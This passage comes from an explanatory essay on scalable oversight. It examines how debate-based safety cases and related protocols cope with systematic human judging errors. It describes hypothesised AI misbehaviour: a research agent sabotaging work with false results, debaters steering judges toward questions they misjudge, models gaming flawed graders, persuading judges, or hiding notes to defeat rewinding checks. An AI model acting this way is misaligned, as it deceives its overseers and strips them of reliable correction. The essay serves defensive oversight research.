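A better test would use people who had been taught a false rule and sincerely believed it. If a protocol failed to correct this planted error, that would be a serious warning. Success would be weaker evidence, because a week-old belief is easier to give up than one backed by years of habit and colleagues who agree. Researchers can also only plant errors that they have thought of.

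### Unnamed biases and questions of value

The method that Liu and colleagues used on detective stories could also test specialists on questions where nobody knows the truth, such as whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. If the specialists' verdicts changed when jargon was added to an argument, the jargon must have influenced some of those verdicts, whichever side was right. However, researchers would have to suspect jargon before they could test for it, and the comparison would miss any bias that affects both versions of the argument equally.

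Tests that use checkable questions or finished research can catch a bias that nobody has named, because a wrong answer counts as wrong whatever caused it. Researchers can look for the cause later. Go players, for example, had no name for their prejudice against the early corner invasion before programs began to play it. But none of these tests would detect an unnamed bias on a question that nobody can check. Researchers could at best measure how often such biases turn up on checkable questions and guess that the rate is similar elsewhere.

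Questions of value pose a different problem, because there may be no agreed truth to test against. For example, should a model tell a frightened patient the odds of survival if the patient has not asked? Studies of how patients react would help, but they would not settle how much weight to give honesty against comfort. Carro and colleagues left politically polarised topics out of their experiment for a similar reason. A debate may change people's minds on such topics, but a researcher often has no objective way to tell whether their judgement has improved.

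Researchers could still test whether a verdict is stable by varying the order of the arguments or giving people more facts. But even a stable verdict may reflect a prejudice that everyone shares. For much of history, both educated and uneducated people accepted slavery, and reordering the arguments would not have exposed the mistake.

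## Can oversight withstand errors that nobody has located?

Anyone who argues that an AI system is safe because people supervised its training needs to know how often those people were wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, where they tried to write out such an argument in full. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send questions to the agent in an offline data centre, and about 12 hours later it returns something like a research paper. The main risk in their safety case is that the agent sabotages the company's research by reporting false results.

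### Where the safety argument depends on the judges

The developers in this scenario train the agent through debate. Ideally, two models would pursue every argument and counterargument, and a judge would decide the sub-question at the end of each line of argument. That is infeasible, so the models pursue only one line and the judge decides only its last sub-question. Buhl and colleagues argue that well-trained debaters will give nearly the same answers as the full debate. Those answers are true only if the full debate would have reached the truth, which requires the judges to answer well.

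They expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they need evidence that people's systematic errors stay below some limit, which they propose to gather from trial debates. In mathematics and other fields where answers can be checked, researchers could count how often the judges were wrong. Elsewhere, they could at least see whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether known biases affect them.

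Buhl and colleagues give three reasons why this evidence might not be enough. It is unclear how low the error rate has to be, results from checkable fields may not carry over to other questions, and people may have biases that nobody has discovered.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm the remaining errors could do. Nobody can tell in advance where the judges will fail, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They argue that serious sabotage would take many harmful actions. Suppose it takes 50, and the agent performs 1,000 actions before the developers retrain it (both numbers are invented). An error rate of 1% would allow about ten harmful actions, too few for the sabotage to succeed, while a rate of 10% would allow about 100, which might be enough. The argument therefore holds even if the judges share some errors, but one widespread misconception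 could defeat it.

Irving, who was then chief scientist at UK AISI, and his co-authors think moral and emotional biases are probably less common in AI research than elsewhere, but they still expect errors of reasoning. Irving has pointed out that people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. This bias would matter a great deal here because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research. Specialists who hope a scheme works could share the bias with everyone else.

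People are also too slow to judge every training debate, so a model would imitate their verdicts. It would copy the errors people share if it imitated them accurately, and any inaccuracy would add new errors. Current models do not always respond to a debate as people do. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading debates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also improved, from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these models to imitate human judges, and such training would presumably help.

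Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, and they say the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes the same weakness by comparing the model to a student whose tests are written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks even though the student knows they are flawed. Anthropic suggests studying this on tasks where researchers know the true score.

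It also suggests training models only on easy tasks that people can judge reliably, in the hope that the models will do well on hard ones too. This keeps the judges' mistakes on hard tasks out of the training. But someone still has to evaluate the models' answers on hard tasks to find out whether it worked.

### Letting the attacker overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Irving proposes a way to make debate more tolerant of human error. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. One model, the defender, tries to convince the judge of a claim, and another, the attacker, tries to refute it.

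1. The attacker chooses a rule that picks out questions on which it will overrule the judge. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. The two models debate the claim as usual.
3. If a question that the rule covers comes before the judge, the attacker may replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes.
4. The defender wins only if the claim still stands.

Suppose ε is 1% and the judge might have to answer any of 500 equally likely questions. The judge is then wrong on at most five, and the attacker may overrule up to five answers. If a false claim would win only because of the judge's mistakes, an attacker that knows the truth can replace exactly those answers with the right ones. The people running the debate don't need to know where the mistakes are.

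The drawback is that the attacker can also overrule correct answers. If a true claim depends on three answers that must all be right, the attacker can defeat it by changing one. Claims with broader support are harder to defeat. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a treatment, and 66 of them really do. The judge may misread five of these 66, and the attacker may overrule the judge on another five. That leaves 56, still a majority.

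Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can win exactly when some argument for its claim would survive errors on a fraction ε of the questions. The scheme therefore rejects some true claims to protect against false ones. That may be a good trade-off for a safety argument, since developers can decline to act on a claim that loses.

### Which questions count towards ε?

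In that example, every question was equally likely to reach the judge, but in a real debate the models choose what to ask. Suppose people would misjudge 10,000 of the million questions that come up in ordinary work, so that ε is 1%. Debaters trained to win might learn to draw 40% of their questions to the judge from those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong 40% of the time, even though the judge's error rate on ordinary questions would still be 1%.

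Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking. Developers can always observe the debaters' questions, but they may know little about the ones people normally receive. In either case, they would still have to assume that people are wrong on only a fraction ε of the questions.

The choice also determines how many answers the attacker may overrule, and both options cause problems in the steering example. If researchers count the attacker's 1% over the million ordinary questions, it may overrule the answers to any 10,000 of them. That is enough to correct all the judge's mistakes, however often the debaters return to them. But few arguments rely on 10,000 human judgements, so the attacker could also overrule every answer that a true claim depends on.

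If researchers apply the attacker's 1% allowance to the questions that reach the judge, the attacker can correct only one answer in 100, while the judge gets 40 wrong. Raising the allowance to 40% would cover the judge's mistakes but also defeat most true claims. With 99 studies, the attacker could then overrule the judge on 39, so a claim would lose even if 88 studies supported it and the judge had read every study correctly.

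The computer engineer Wei Dai made a related objection in the comments on Irving's post. He replaced the human judge with an imaginary one that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever, which no general method can calculate. The debaters argue about whether one particular program stops, and the attacker may change the judge's answers about a fraction of all possible programs. The programs relevant to this one are such a small part of the total that the attacker can change the answers about all of them. The defender then gets no help from the judge and can win only if it could have proved its claim alone.

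Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether the attacker chooses what to overrule after seeing the question. In Irving's step-by-step version, it does. Making the attacker choose beforehand might weaken the objection. The attacker could still cover the judge's usual mistakes, since these don't depend on the claim under debate, but it could no longer select the answers that support a particular claim. However, it would have to know about all the mistakes in advance.

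### A frozen copy of the attacker

The attacker's rule has to specify how to treat every question that might come up, and that list is too long for anyone to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of the attacker at the start of the debate. To find out whether the rule covers a question, the researchers ask the copy. They restore it to its saved state after each answer, so it can't remember earlier questions or change its policy during the debate. The defender and the attacker both continue from that saved point, so each should be able to tell how the copy would answer.

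Before the debate, the researchers ask the copy about a random sample of questions to check that it does not overrule the judge too often. A copy that stays within a 1% limit would reject no more than about 100 of 10,000 questions, give or take ten, while one that rejects 2% would reject about 200. The check takes little effort because no person has to answer the questions, but researchers must know which mix of questions to sample from.

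Before the debate begins, the copy must also have a response to every question that might come up. Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard. Building up the copy's policy as the debate moves from one sub-question to the next might be easier. But different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so the attacker's allowance can't simply be divided among the branches, and Irving did not know how to solve this. The scheme's guarantees are also less clear when the debaters have limited ability, as real models do, since an attacker can overrule the judge's mistakes only if it can recognise them.

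### Can anyone measure ε?

Dai also asked how researchers could set ε. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment, but for many important questions, nobody has correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied with two suggestions. Researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a larger, more expert team with more time. The difference between these answers and the ordinary judges' would give them some idea of ε, if they know which mix of questions to use. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing", but expected developers to need it for many safety settings. He did not address the analogy with computer programs.

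The first suggestion has the same limit as sandwiching. Suppose ordinary judges and an expert team answer the same 1,000 questions. They disagree on 30, and the experts are right each time. On another 20, both groups make the same mistake. The comparison misses those 20 errors, so it puts the judges' error rate at 3% when it is really 5%. If the researchers set ε at 3%, the attacker can't overrule all the errors, and some false claims may win.

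The second suggestion would show how much protection the developers can add while keeping the system useful, which may be less than they need. If the system stops being useful when it is protected against errors on 2% of questions, and people are wrong on 5%, nothing in the procedure would warn the developers that the protection is too weak.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought oversight research needed a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. A model may therefore be able to raise ε through what it writes. If so, an estimate of ε based on people who answer questions calmly and alone could be too low for people who have just read a persuasive argument.

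### Protocols from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since designed several protocols that limit how much can depend on a few human answers. In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, one model divides its claim into sub-claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The protocol is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, but it works only if small changes in these probabilities would not change the conclusion. The researchers named protection against systematic human error as a goal for future work.

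#### Arguments that depend on too little

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) made this requirement a rule of the debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their example, an AI agent wants to justify a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers support it. If it claims that 50 of 99 papers do, one mistake would overturn the conclusion, and a critic would have to check all 50. Under their rule, the agent loses the debate for relying on such a fragile argument.

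If the agent claims that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, the critic can check one of those 66 at random. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so the critic has about a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one. The debate then continues about that paper, perhaps by dividing the question of whether it is correct into sub-claims. With three levels, one debate has at least about a one-in-64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. Repeating the debate about 290 times would raise that chance to 99%. Checking every sub-claim could take nearly a million human judgements if every claim had 99 sub-claims.

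This rule would also protect against scattered human errors, because a judge would have to misread at least 17 papers before a false claim could appear to have the support of 66. But a misconception that the judges share, such as a misunderstanding of statistical significance, could lead them to accept the same unjustified conclusion in 17 papers. The protocol cannot detect this, because it compares the agent's last answer with the human judgement and treats the judgement as correct.

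Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such problems if it can only ask human judges questions. They suggest that progress may require relaxing that assumption, although they find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgement. Research on human biases may be a modest substitute, since it gives some idea of which answers to distrust.

#### Checking without a truthful debater

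Debate requires at least one of the two models to be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removed that requirement for tasks whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. A single model does the task and reports the answers people would have given along the way. A checker then puts a random sample of those questions to real people. If errors in 1% of the answers would not change the result, the model must misreport more than 1% of them to produce a false result. A sample of 200 would include at least one misreported answer about 87% of the time, even if the task needed a million human judgements.

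The sample shows whether the model reported people's answers correctly, not whether people were right. The tolerance offers some protection against human error, because the result is still correct if the model reports honestly and people are wrong on less than 1% of the questions the task involves. But Chen and colleagues count the 1% over the task's own questions, so the steering problem returns if the task relies heavily on questions that people misjudge.

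Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks tolerant of errors by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods work well against slips but less well against misconceptions. Most of the French-speaking clinicians, for example, got the question about positive tests wrong even in the clearer format. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are tolerant enough for their method.

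*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version that uses saved copies much as Irving's proposal does. The checker asks the model a question, restores it to an earlier state and asks another, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore, which would also undermine Irving's frozen copy.

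Guan and colleagues tested the method on calculations that used a program for recognising handwritten digits in place of human judges. The checker typically consulted this program about 76 times, while running the largest calculation in full would have required 67 million consultations. They counted the program's answers as correct by definition. If the program had mistaken every seven for a one, the method would have confirmed results based on that mistake just as efficiently.

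*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate generally treat human judgements "as defining what is correct". Its protocol instead allows for people who make mistakes while checking a model's claim. For example, to check that a conference schedule has no conflicts, a person might compare randomly chosen entries with the speakers' requirements. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure.

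If each check has a 20% chance of exposing a false claim, only about 1% of false claims would survive 20 checks. But if a reviewer wrongly rejects a sound entry 3% of the time, a true claim would survive all 20 checks only 54% of the time. To choose the number of checks, researchers need limits on both kinds of error, and the protocol takes these limits as given. A shared error could make those limits wrong. If every reviewer forgets that some speakers gave their availability in another time zone, more checks by the same kind of reviewer will not expose the resulting conflicts.

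Researchers can test part of the theory without knowing the right answers. UK AISI calls for experiments with people to test how small changes to the inputs affect an oversight protocol's results. If a verdict changes when researchers alter 1% of the human answers at random, it depends too heavily on a few of them. A verdict that withstands random changes could still be vulnerable to shared errors, which may be concentrated in the answers that matter most.

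### Confidence, discussion, time and assistance

Developers could also try to improve the judges' answers before any protocol uses them. UK AISI lists several ways to do this as open research questions, and some should work better than others against shared errors.

One approach is to give confident judges more weight. Suppose seven of ten judges choose the wrong answer and three choose the right one. We can weight each vote by how many percentage points the judge's confidence is above 50%, the level of a pure guess. If the seven are only 55% sure and the three are 95% sure, the wrong answer gets 35 points and the right one gets 135. But if a misconception makes the seven 80% sure, the wrong answer gets 210 points and wins. The French-speaking clinicians were similarly confident about the positive-test problem, which most of them got wrong.

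UK AISI also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. To identify them, researchers need questions with known answers. If experts supplied those answers and share a misconception with most of the judges, the few judges who know better will look overconfident and lose influence.

Pooling judgements without weights removes only the random part of the error, as the averaging formula showed. Discussion can do more if someone in the group can demonstrate the right answer. One person who works through the positive-test problem using counts of people might persuade a room of doctors. Discussion is less likely to help when everyone starts with the same misconception, since they may grow more confident in it. One dissenter is not always enough, either. When Inglis and colleagues showed mathematicians an objection to a proof they had accepted, most still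 accepted the proof.

Giving judges more time helps mainly with mistakes caused by haste, and it leaves developers with fewer verdicts to train on. UK AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions and save their time for those in between. A shared misconception can make a hard question seem easy, so judges who follow this advice may spend the least time on the questions that mislead them.

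AI assistance can introduce new shared errors. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described an assistant that searches the web and writes a report to help people check facts. The assistant was better at fact-checking than the people it helped, but worse than experts. Bridgers warned that people's average accuracy could rise with the assistant's help, while on the questions it got wrong they did worse than they would have done alone. The talk gave no figures.

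| Mistakes in 1,000 questions | Judges alone | Judges with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right (900 questions) | 270 | 45 |
| Assistant is wrong (100 questions) | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 105 |

The assistant removes about two-thirds of the mistakes but doubles them where it is wrong. Most of the remaining mistakes now have a common source, so pooling several judges' answers will be less effective. Experts who use the same assistant to score the experiment may make the same mistakes.

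Bridgers's team was considering hiding the assistant's verdict and showing only its evidence, or presenting arguments for different verdicts. Either approach might encourage people to form their own view. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, however, suggestions for checking the model's answer did not improve accuracy.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to overrule a mistaken majority in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

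One of their examples is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 of 100 people answer yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% of people to answer yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%.

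| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 83% | 65% |
| No | 17% | 35% |

The method picks "no" because more people chose it than the group predicted, even though most people voted yes. This works because people who know the right answer often also know that the mistake is common, while those who make the mistake don't expect many others to disagree.

The method might find the right answer to the positive-test question. When Manrai and colleagues asked the question again in 2014, 14 of 61 people answered correctly. Suppose the only options had been 2% and 95%, so that the other 47 people, or 77%, chose 95%. If they expected nine in ten colleagues to agree with them, and those who chose 2% expected eight in ten to choose 95%, the average prediction for 95% would be about 88%. The method would then pick 2%, because more people chose it than predicted.

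Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than the group predicted, only works if a minority know better. If nobody on a panel of physicists in 1880 had doubted the aether, no answer that rejected it could have been surprisingly popular. A very small minority may not be enough. Suppose 98 of 100 people are wrong and expect 97% to agree with them, while the other two expect 95% to be wrong. The wrong answer is then more popular than predicted, so it wins.

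The method can also favour a mistaken minority. Suppose five people in 100 believe that the Moon landings were faked. The other 95 expect 1% of people to believe this, and the five expect 20%. The average prediction is just under 2%, so the false belief, held by 5%, is surprisingly popular. An oversight experiment would therefore be safer if it checked surprisingly popular answers independently instead of accepting them as true.

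A persuasive model could mislead the minority that the method depends on. If it convinced 30 of the 35 people who knew about Harrisburg, 95% would answer yes. With the same kinds of predictions as before, the average prediction would be 89%, below the actual 95%, so the wrong answer would win. Researchers could prevent this by collecting votes and predictions before anyone reads the model's argument. That requires the question to exist beforehand, so people couldn't vote in advance on a research paper that the model has yet to write.
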